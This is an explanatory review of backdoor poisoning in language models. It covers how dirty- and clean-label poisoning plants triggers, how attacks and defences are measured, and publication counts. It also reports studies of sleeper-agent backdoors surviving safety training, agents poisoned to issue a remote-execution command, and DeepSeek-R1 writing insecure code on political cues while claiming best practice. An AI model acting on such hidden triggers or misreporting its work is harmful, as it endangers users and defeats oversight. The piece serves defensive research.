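# Backdoor attacks and defences in language models, and the imbalance between them

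## What is a backdoor in a language model, and how are attacks and defences measured?

A backdoor in a language model, sometimes called a trojan, is hidden behaviour, trained into the model, that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a trait of the whole text, such as its style. Without it, the model answers much as an untampered model would. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to the model's training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when researchers trained an image classifier to put any picture with a small added patch into a class of their choice.

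Language models now write a great deal of software, and some write the code that describes computer chips. A hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to a chip's design or circuitry, stays in the finished chip because nobody can patch manufactured hardware. It therefore matters how much researchers know about keeping backdoors out as well as putting them in. Counting papers is not enough to compare these two kinds of knowledge, because publishing an attack and publishing a defence require different kinds of proof.

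### How poisoning produces a backdoor

Poisoned examples may carry wrong labels (dirty-label poisoning) or keep their correct ones (clean-label poisoning). Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, define both in symbols. Let D be the clean training set of inputs x with labels y, and let t(x) be an input with the trigger added. The attacker wants inputs whose true label is yₛ to receive the target label yₜ instead. The poisoned examples are then:

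Dirty-label: {(t(x), yₜ) : (x, y) ∈ D, y = yₛ}

Clean-label: {(t(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D, y = yₜ}

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to inputs from a source class and relabels them as the target class. Clean-label poisoning adds the trigger only to inputs that already belong to the target class, so a reviewer who checks every label finds no error, but the model still learns to associate the trigger with the target. For a model that writes free text, the "label" is a behaviour, such as answering or refusing. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but make more realistic assumptions about what an attacker can do.

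Neither the trigger nor the poisoned training has much effect alone, which is why ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues measured this by giving a clean model and a poisoned model the same inputs with and without the trigger. For each of the four combinations they computed a margin g, the model's raw score for the target label minus its score for the true one. The part of the shift that exists only when trigger and poisoning meet is:

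I = [g(poisoned model, trigger) − g(poisoned model, no trigger)] − [g(clean model, trigger) − g(clean model, no trigger)]

In three dirty-label attacks on a news-classification task, the trigger moved the clean model's margin by at most 0.7, and poisoning moved the margin on ordinary inputs by at most 2.9. The trigger and poisoning together moved it by 15 to 27, and their interaction (I) accounted for at least 86.6 per cent of the total. These results come from narrow classification and may differ for open-ended writing.

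### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and malware

Jailbreaks and prompt injections resemble backdoors from the outside. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get round the limits on what a model will produce. A prompt injection exploits the way applications join trusted instructions and untrusted text into one input. For example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them. Both attacks work on a model that nobody has tampered with, but a backdoor needs tampering beforehand, and its trigger should have little effect on a clean copy of the same model. The categories can overlap. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can train a model so that the trigger works as a universal jailbreak.

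Malware in a model file is also different from a learned backdoor. A language model consists of weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces, and code that runs them. Microsoft, which published research on backdoor detection in February 2026, distinguishes tampering with the code from tampering with the weights. Malicious code can run as soon as someone loads the file, and conventional malware scanners are the first line of defence against it. Scanners that look for malicious code can't detect a learned backdoor because it is a pattern in the weights.

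### Where a backdoor enters, and what a defender can reach

Attackers have the most opportunity to plant a backdoor during pretraining, when a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of text. Developers collect this text from across the internet, and a published dataset may be only a list of links to pages that other people control. The defender at this stage is the developer, who has access to the data. The developer can compare each download with a cryptographic fingerprint that the dataset's provider published. This detects later changes to a page, but it cannot show that the page was harmless when the provider recorded it. Developers can also filter the text, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned examples in a large corpus may be very difficult.

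Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, often to make the model follow instructions or match the preferences of human raters. This dataset is small enough to inspect more closely, but its examples may come from many contributors, any of whom could be hostile. According to *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later training stage can overwrite poison from an earlier one. However, researchers have also built backdoors that survive both fine-tuning and safety training, so defenders cannot rely on later training to remove them.

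Many organisations download a model that someone else trained, or an adapter, which is a small set of additional weights that changes how an existing model behaves. Either can also contain a backdoor. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of attacks through shared adapters, instruction data and human feedback. The supplier of a model may have controlled all of its training. The recipient has the weights but seldom the training data, and can examine the model's internal activity, compare the model with a trusted version or train it further.

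Customers who use a model through an online service have even less access. They can send prompts, read the answers and filter both. The scanner that Microsoft described needs no further training and no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but it needs the model files, so these customers cannot use it. Their remaining option is to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the damage that any single output can do. A defence that requires the training data may work very well but still be of no use to most people who run the model.

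### Success rate, clean performance and poisoning rate

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker intended. Clean performance is how well the model does its ordinary task on inputs without a trigger. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines both as fractions and adds that an effective attack keeps clean accuracy high, because a visible drop would reveal the attack. For models that write code, a common measure of clean performance is Pass@1, the share of coding tasks on which the first answer passes the tests.

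The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. A rate of 0.5 per cent means 50 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000, but 50,000 in a dataset of ten million. A low rate is therefore poor evidence that an attack is easy unless the size of the dataset is also given.

In an invented example, testers send 200 prompts containing the trigger to a code-writing model with a backdoor. The attacker's intended behaviour appears in 180 of the answers, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 90 per cent. The testers then apply a defence and repeat the test. The behaviour appears in 20 answers, an ASR of 10 per cent, while the model's score on ordinary tasks falls from 42 per cent to 40. This looks like a good trade-off, because the defence lowers the ASR by 80 percentage points and clean performance by only two.

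It may be one, but the four percentages are not enough to show it. With 200 prompts, an observed rate of 10 per cent is consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 15 per cent. The two-point loss could be due to chance if the set of ordinary tasks was small. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently one time in ten, seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). And ASR gives a clumsy line of code the same weight as a hole in a security check.

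The number of attacks counted as successful depends on how success is defined and who judges it. A classifier's answer either matches the target label or does not. For open-ended text, *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) counts a rude reply, or a refusal without a valid reason, as a success for the attacker. It uses a strong language model to make the yes-or-no judgement because human judging is subjective and costly. Rando and colleagues list weaknesses of such judges. Many count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even when its content is harmless, and some can themselves be attacked. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses.

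Evaluations often lack a baseline as well. A rate of 10 per cent after the defence means little of the backdoor is left if an untampered model shows the behaviour on 8 per cent of the same prompts, but it is a substantial remainder if the untampered model never does. A rigorous baseline requires training a clean model for comparison, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

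Some defences flag suspicious inputs instead of repairing the model, and ASR alone is not enough to evaluate them. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes one such detector and measures the share of backdoor inputs it catches (the true positive rate) and the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags (the false positive rate). Even a small false positive rate matters because triggers are rare. If 100 prompts in a million contain a trigger, a detector that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

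The most serious omission is failing to test a defence against different kinds of attack. Zeng and colleagues tested the defence BEEAR on one language model. It reduced the average ASR to 17.3 per cent for dirty-label attacks, but the ASR stayed around 90 per cent for clean-label attacks. Researchers who tested only dirty-label attacks could have truthfully reported just the lower figure.

### "Some attack" and "every attack"

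Let S(a, m) be the ASR when attack a plants a backdoor in model m. Researchers who publish an attack claim that:

∃a ∃m : S(a, m) ≥ τ

In words, at least one attack reaches a worrying success rate τ on at least one model. One sound experiment is enough to establish this.

Now put a defence d in place. Write S(a, m, d) for the success rate that remains, L(a, m, d) for the clean performance that the defence costs, and A for the class of attacks that the defence is meant to stop. The corresponding claim is:

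∀a ∈ A : S(a, m, d) ≤ ε and L(a, m, d) ≤ δ

The claim is that every attack in the class succeeds at a rate of no more than ε, and that the defence never reduces clean performance by more than δ. Readers usually expect this to hold for many models too, so the claim has to cover every attack on each of those models. The invented example above confirms it for one attack on one model, with ε at 10 per cent and δ at two points.

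Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, describes defence claims as "implicitly universal" and says that attack claims "need only be existential". A single attack in A with a success rate above ε refutes the defence and is publishable as an attack in its own right. A defence that stops an attack does not refute the attack claim, because the attack still worked on the undefended model.

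Much then depends on what A contains, which the threat model determines by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the defender can access. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what would count as a failure. They add that an attack outside the stated class may be valuable research, but does not break a defence that was never claimed to stop it. Vassilev and colleagues also judge a mitigation by how well it withstands unforeseen attacks.

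The most important attacks in the class are adaptive ones, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified and limited only by the threat model. If the defenders then change their method, it has to be tested again with an attack that accounts for the change. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic evaluations use only non-adaptive attacks, which can make a defence look safer than it is.

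When even a determined attempt to break a defence fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may have been weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a way to tell these apart in image classifiers. They altered each defended model so that a successful attack was certain to exist, then ran the original evaluation on the altered model. The evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test.

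The "every attack" claim is even harder to support for backdoors in language models, because the attacker acts during training. Each new adaptive attack requires another poisoned model, which limits how many attacks testers can try. The class A is also hard to define. In image classification, researchers could limit an attacker to changing each pixel by a small fixed amount. Rando and colleagues find no comparable limit for language models, where the poison can enter at several stages of training and the hidden behaviour can be almost anything the model can write.

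## Do researchers publish more about attacks than about defences?

One would expect more papers on attacks than on defences, because it is harder to show that a defence works than that an attack does. Most of the available counts do show more attack papers, but the size of the gap varies. The largest count covers AI security in general. Counts for backdoors in language models include far fewer papers, and in one of them defences outnumber attacks.

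### Attack and defence papers across AI security

Zhang started from the bibliographies of 16 systematization of knowledge (SoK) papers, which are surveys that organise and assess the research in one area of security. Zhang labelled each cited work by its main contribution. Attack papers find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way to exploit a weakness. Defence papers present ways to prevent, detect or mitigate such attacks, or to certify that a system can withstand them. Zhang based the label on the work's title and the SoK paper's description of it, with the abstract as a fallback. Zhang put surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers with no dominant contribution in a third group and left it out of the analysis.

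After duplicate titles were removed, 644 papers were classified as attacks and 518 as defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang then counted the relevant papers in 21 further surveys on subjects such as jailbreaks, deepfakes and model theft. Zhang computed a ratio for 15 of these surveys, and the average was 2.15 attack papers per defence paper.

The gap was much wider at security venues than at AI venues. Security conferences and journals had published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers (2.10 to 1), compared with 332 and 297 at AI venues (1.12 to 1). All four leading security conferences published more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios from 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS to 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security. Four large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) published slightly more defence papers than attack papers. Computer vision was an exception among the AI fields,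 with 4.64 attack papers per defence paper at CVPR and 17 at ECCV. Zhang suggests that this reflects the long influence of research on fooling image classifiers, and that publishing norms differ between research communities.

Attack and defence papers appeared in similar, small numbers until about 2015. Attack papers pulled ahead around 2016, and the gap widened between 2017 and 2022 and was largest in 2021. After 2022 both totals fall and the gap narrows, but Zhang warns against treating this as a real change. SoK papers take time to research, review and publish, so they cite few of the newest works. For the same reason, the count includes little research on recent language models.

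### How much the ratio depends on a few surveys

Zhang published separate counts for each SoK paper, so anyone can recalculate the ratio without some of those papers. The separate counts add up to more than 644 and 518 because several SoK papers may cite the same work.

| SoK papers included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
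| All 16, duplicates kept | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the survey of certified robustness, duplicates kept | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without the survey of black-box attacks, duplicates kept | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without either of these two, duplicates kept | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Removing duplicates shrinks the attack total by 18 per cent but the defence total by only 8 per cent, because SoK papers overlap more in the attacks they cite than in the defences. Counting citations rather than distinct papers therefore makes the imbalance look larger.

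Two surveys have an especially large effect on the ratio. One covers certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that certain changes to an input cannot alter a model's answer. It contributes 162 defence papers, more than a quarter of all the defence papers, and 19 attack papers. The other covers black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a model but cannot see inside it. It contributes 172 attack papers and only five defence papers. Leaving out one survey at a time gives between 1.10 and 1.92 attack papers per defence paper, so attack papers are always more numerous, but the size of the imbalance is very uncertain.

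Twelve of the 16 individual surveys also cite more attack papers than defence papers, according to the table, although Zhang's text gives the number as 11. The median survey cites about 1.8 attack papers for each defence paper, and extreme cases affect this figure less than they affect a total.

A harder problem is that a survey's subject largely determines what it cites. The five most attack-heavy SoK papers each cover a particular kind of attack or evasion, while three of the four defence-heavy ones cover protective methods, such as guardrails against jailbreaks. A sample with more surveys of protective methods would have a lower ratio, and there is no obvious correct mix. Zhang acknowledges that a survey's citations reflect how its authors present the field and do not directly measure the field's total output. A larger sample from a bibliographic database would be a better test.

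Some labels are also debatable. Zhang classifies tools for evading facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but people who use them to avoid surveillance might well call them defences. Without the survey of these tools, the ratio of attacks to defences, with duplicates included, falls from 1.40 to 1.34.

The average ratio of 2.15 in the further surveys is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging ratios favours the side in the numerator. If one survey cites 50 attacks and 10 defences, and another cites 10 attacks and 50 defences, they cite 60 of each in total, but their average ratio is 2.6. Zhang's 15 surveys have 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers in total, a ratio of 1.68. Zhang's table also lists a survey of machine unlearning (methods for removing the influence of particular training data) with 14 attack and 68 defence papers, but gives no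 ratio for it. Including this survey reduces the average to 2.03 and the combined ratio to 1.45.

### Counts for backdoors

None of the 16 SoK papers or the further surveys is about backdoors. The closest are four surveys of jailbreaks and safeguards in language models, which together cite 156 attack papers and 86 defence papers (1.81 to 1). But jailbreaks require no access to a model's training, so research on them may have developed differently from backdoor research.

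Surveys of language-model backdoors provide a more direct count. Zhou and colleagues list 31 attacks and 26 defences in their summary tables, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Their text discusses roughly 75 attacks and just under 50 defences, or about 1.6 to 1. Both counts include some works that a strict count would exclude. At least three of the 31 attacks search for harmful prompts without tampering with the model, and researchers originally built some of the defences for image or speech systems. The tables give no known defence for ten of the 31 attacks, but this may mean only that nobody had tested one.

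*A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) individually describes more defences than attacks, about 35 compared with about 30, although its stated aim was mainly to review attacks and discuss defences only briefly. All of the attacks date from 2023 or 2024, but nearly a third of the defences are older, and one dates from 2018. Among works from 2023 and 2024 alone, there are about 29 attacks and 24 defences, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. Older defences still count if they work on current models, but a defence designed for a small text classifier may be of little help with a model that writes free text.

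The imbalance is much clearer for models that write or analyse code. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, searched six databases for papers on the security of these models published between 2018 and August 2024. They screened about 12,000 results and followed references to find papers the search had missed. Of the 68 papers they selected, 16 dealt with backdoor attacks and four with backdoor defences. They describe research on these defences as "still in its early stages".

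This search is better evidence than the citations in a general survey because it followed stated rules for finding and selecting papers. Its security keywords included seven terms for attacks and only two for defences, but this probably had little effect, since a paper about a defence normally names the attack it is meant to stop. The small number of papers is a bigger limitation, because one more defence paper would have reduced the ratio from 4.0 to 3.2.

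The four defences also leave much of the problem uncovered. Two look for poisoned examples in the training data, one changes the training process, and one looks for triggers in the inputs to a finished model. Only one team tested its defence on code generation. The others used tasks such as finding defects, detecting duplicate code and summarising programs. This review therefore included only one defence paper relevant to chip design, where the danger lies in the code that the model writes.

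Research on generating hardware code has grown quickly since then. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, reviewed 102 papers about models that write Verilog, a widely used language for describing circuits. Six of the papers appeared in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 66 in the first nine months or so of 2025. The review covers the models, their datasets, methods for improving them, and ways to make their output meet human requirements, including security, efficiency, copyright and the avoidance of invented content. Because security is only one of its topics, these figures cannot serve as a ratio of attacks to defences.

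Backdoor defence is nevertheless a substantial field when research on all kinds of models is included. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) analysed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. These conferences published seven such papers from 2018 to 2020, but 51 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. About three-quarters of the papers appeared at AI conferences, which is consistent with Zhang's finding that AI venues publish relatively more defence research. The study covers only defences, so it cannot show whether attack research grew faster.

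The surveys suggest that researchers publish modestly more about attacks than about defences for language models in general, or about the same amount on each. The evidence for a large imbalance is strongest for code models, where it comes from 20 papers and a search that ended in August 2024.

### What paper counts leave out

A single label leaves out part of a paper that contributes both an attack and a defence. The tables by Zhou and colleagues contain two examples. One team proposed an attack that uses writing style as its trigger and a defence against it, but the work appears only among the attacks. Another team proposed an attack that spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation, along with a defence, and this work appears only among the defences. Zhang labels papers by their dominant contribution, which loses the same kind of information.

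Paper counts also give every paper equal weight, however much it adds to knowledge. Ten attack papers may describe minor variations on one method, and a single general defence could make all ten attacks obsolete. One new attack can also defeat several defences that had seemed independent. A field with equal numbers of attack and defence papers could therefore still have very little reliable protection.

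The quality of the evidence also varies. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated more than 73 per cent of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images that are easy by current standards. Only about 20 per cent of the papers used the more demanding ImageNet-1K, and tests with adaptive attacks were very rare. The count of 183 papers therefore overstates the number of dependable defences. Attack papers have weaknesses too. Zhou and colleagues complain that many researchers test their attacks only against defences that filter suspicious text and neglect more advanced ones. Such tests can show that an attack works, but they reveal little about how it would do against a prepared defender.

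Nearly 60 per cent of the defences that Abad and colleagues studied act on a model after training, and another 33 per cent change the training itself. Methods that act only before training, for example by cleaning the data, make up less than 5 per cent even when counted together with methods that combine stages. An organisation that wants to screen its training data therefore has far fewer published options than the total of 183 suggests.

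Counts of papers leave out unpublished work. Companies have strong reasons to protect their models but less reason to describe how they do it. Zhang gives an example from research on model extraction, the unauthorised copying of a model. The researchers who surveyed that area knew of no industry defences against several kinds of threat. Zhang takes this as a sign of how little defensive practice becomes public, since companies may have defences that outsiders don't know about. The published record could therefore make defence look weaker than it is. It may also understate attacks, because criminals who plant backdoors have no reason to write papers about them.

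Secret defences are a poor substitute for published ones. They may protect a company's own customers, but outside researchers cannot test or improve them, and a chip designer who downloads a model from another supplier cannot use them.

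## What have attack studies shown, and have backdoors been found in use?

A handful of experiments have done the most to change what researchers believe about backdoors. Experiments since 2024 have weakened developers' hopes that safety training would remove a backdoor, or that a huge amount of clean text would stop a small amount of poisoned text from having an effect. In all of them, researchers attacked models that they had trained or altered themselves. Public evidence of similar attacks on models in ordinary use is much harder to find.

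### Backdoors that survived safety training

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published experiments on "sleeper agents", language models they had trained to contain backdoors. They tried to remove the backdoors with safety training, the later stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A range of safety methods failed, as Microsoft notes in its research on detection. The experiments covered an attacker who can fine-tune the model directly, such as a dishonest supplier or an insider. It remained unclear whether an outsider could do the same by planting text in a public dataset.

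### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Researchers studying that outsider used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Under this assumption, the largest models look the safest, because they are trained on more text and the attacker would soon need an impractical amount of poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre for AI and data science).

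The team assumed an attacker who could place a fixed number of documents in the pretraining data. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into clean text, and gave the larger models more clean text. The hidden behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

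The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, although the poisoned share of its training text was more than 20 times smaller.

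The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate (ASR), even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The result was the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

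The "near-constant" finding applies only to the range tested. The experiments used three quantities of poison, which is enough to place the threshold for gibberish between 100 and 250 documents but not to show that it is the same at every model size. Two opposing effects may also be cancelling out, since extra clean text dilutes the poison while larger models learn from fewer examples. These effects may not stay in balance in models far larger than 13 billion parameters. However, the team also trained some of the smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, with similar results, which suggests that dilution alone has little effect.

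This makes some official advice look doubtful. In guidance on data security, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and American, British and New Zealand agencies recommend adding clean data, so that it outnumbers a small number of poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues found some support for this in a separate test, where a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text after the poisoning. Mixing more clean text in with the poison had much less effect. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean examples can even strengthen a backdoor.

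Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They considered the earlier evidence on survival inconclusive. Hubinger's team had found that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, but had not planted them during pretraining. Another team had planted backdoors during pretraining and some survived, but its models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size.

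### From harmful text to harmful actions

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed a backdoor through the whole process in agents, which are models that act on a computer instead of only writing text. The hidden behaviour was to issue a fixed command that would let an attacker run any program on the user's machine.

The attacker in this study can only add documents to the pretraining text, up to 0.1 per cent of the total. The attacker does not know the model's design, the rest of its data or how the developer will train it later. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Each model then went through three further stages of clean training, which taught it to follow instructions, match human preferences and complete command-line tasks.

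They tested two kinds of trigger. One was an unusual string that the attacker has to place in something the agent will read. The other was ordinary-looking text that can occur in the user's own request, so the attacker need not do anything after the training data is poisoned. The paper's main figure for the largest model is an ASR of 92.7 per cent with the ordinary-looking trigger. But Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any one of them contained the command. They also published the share of individual answers that contained it, which is much lower:

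| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | At least one success in 32 answers | Successes per single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary-looking text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary-looking text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Unusual string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Unusual string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Unusual string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

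Hu and colleagues argue that the first measure is appropriate because an agent in use encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but the chance that the attack on the largest model succeeds in a single encounter with the trigger is closer to one in two, or one in fifty with the unusual string.

The two measures together imply that some prompts were much more susceptible than others. If every answer had the same independent 1.8 per cent chance of containing the command, about 44 per cent of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 tries (1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44), but only 10.5 per cent did. Repeating a prompt that has failed therefore helps the attacker less than the average suggests.

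Hu and colleagues also tested clean models trained in the same way, a baseline that many backdoor evaluations lack. The clean models never produced the command, even when the prompt contained a trigger. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of answers when the trigger was absent. They also scored about as well as the clean models on ordinary tasks, so a developer who tested only general ability would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

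Each figure in the table is an average over three training runs, and the results varied considerably between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-looking trigger, they ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. The average rose with model size for both triggers. This fits the finding that larger models are no harder to poison, but three model sizes are a weak basis for predictions about leading commercial models, especially as the largest is small by current standards. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that they could not afford to check.

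A rate of 0.1 per cent is also a lot of poison, roughly half a million short documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with the unusual string and a single training run of the largest model. At 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents, about 14 of 1,000 prompts produced the command at least once in 32 answers. With twenty times as much poison, only about eight did, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance variation. The 2,500 documents contain about as many tokens as the 250 longer ones that reliably made a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish. A more complex behaviour that has to survive further training may need more poison, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

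In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the command was always the same. They did not test whether poisoned pretraining text can teach a model to write subtle flaws suited to each piece of code it works on, a possibility they call particularly worrying. It is also the possibility that matters most in chip design, where other researchers have attacked models by poisoning their fine-tuning data.

### Reports from outside the laboratory

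Microsoft's February 2026 research, the government guidance and the incident record discussed below contain no confirmed case of a backdoor in a model that people use, though they contain several things that are easily mistaken for one. To confirm a case, investigators would have to find a hidden behaviour in the weights of such a model and show that somebody planted it.

The most common case is malware in model files. The Next Web (2026) reported that the security company Protect AI had scanned more than four million models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3 per cent. The article gives no breakdown by type and identifies no trained-in backdoor. It also says two other security firms found models with "hidden backdoors" in 2024, but journalists often use "backdoor" for malicious code that gives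 an intruder access to a computer. Such code is a real danger, and a large number of infected files shows that attackers already use model-sharing sites, but it doesn't show what behaviour the models have learned.

Several security companies have also published demonstrations. Microsoft's February work used backdoors its own researchers had put into open models. In November, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described how an attacker could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can detect such edits. Two days later, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discussed how poisoned datasets and saved models can let an attacker run code on a victim's computer. Microsoft's summaries of both publications describe possible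 attacks and name no victims.

In October 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries published guidance on the AI supply chain, which they updated in March 2026. It states that joint reporting has "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". The passage names no attacker, victim or model. That reporting may be the data security guidance from May 2025, but that document describes no incident either. It cites research from 2023 to support calling the poisoning of web-scale datasets a viable threat. Intelligence agencies may know of cases that they cannot discuss, so their statement deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check it. It also does not specify backdoors, and data poisoning can instead be an attempt to make a model generally worse or to spread false information.

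The supply-chain guidance also cites research from 2025 in which several organisations reported being victims of data poisoning. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reported that 26 per cent of 3,001 security managers in the United States and United Kingdom worked for organisations that had suffered data poisoning. The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey for ISMS.online, which sells a platform for managing data privacy and compliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* explains data poisoning as interference with training data to change a model's behaviour, which covers far more than backdoors. The answers are also self-reported, and specialists struggle to find poison in a model even when they know it is there, so it is hard to see how a quarter of these organisations could have established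 that they were victims. Some respondents may have counted ordinary bad data, or attacks that they suspected but never proved.

The closest thing to a backdoor found in a widely used model is in DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The American security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks in 121 contexts and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 tests in all, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. When the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, the model was up to 50 per cent more likely than at baseline to write insecure code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* gives an example in which the model wrote secure code for a payment task. After the researchers added one line about where the customer was based, it wrote code with severe flaws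 and still claimed to have followed best practice. An AI-written summary in a public incident monitor, the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), gives a larger difference, with nearly twice as many flaws for certain groups.

This looks like a trigger, but nobody has shown that anyone planted it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on these subjects, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. It suspects a side effect of training meant to make the model's political answers acceptable to the Chinese authorities, which may have led the model to associate certain groups with anything negative, including bad code. The effect is also a matter of degree, whereas Hu and colleagues' clean models never produced the attacker's command. Even if the effect is accidental, customers who receive the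 insecure code are no better off, and ordinary tests would miss the problem for the same reason they miss a planted backdoor.

### Why few known cases is weak evidence

People can find backdoors only in models they check, and they check few models thoroughly. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, which users often deploy after no more than a quick test. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), these adapters also get no institutional review. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) write in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that detection methods that run the model on test inputs are impractical for screening thousands of adapters with unknown triggers.

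An invented example shows how little a clean record can prove. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of 300,000 shared adapters has a backdoor, which makes 300 in total. Researchers choose 1,000 adapters at random and examine them with a method that catches half of all backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If p is the share of adapters with a backdoor, s the share of backdoors that the method catches and n the number of adapters examined, then:

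P(no backdoor found) = (1 − ps)ⁿ = (1 − 0.001 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The researchers would more likely than not find nothing. If so, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of the adapters had a backdoor, so nearly 1,800 could still have one. Nobody knows s for backdoors made by real attackers, because researchers measure it on backdoors they made themselves. Microsoft found that its scanner works less well on backdoors that lead to varied outputs, such as insecure code, than on those that produce a fixed response.

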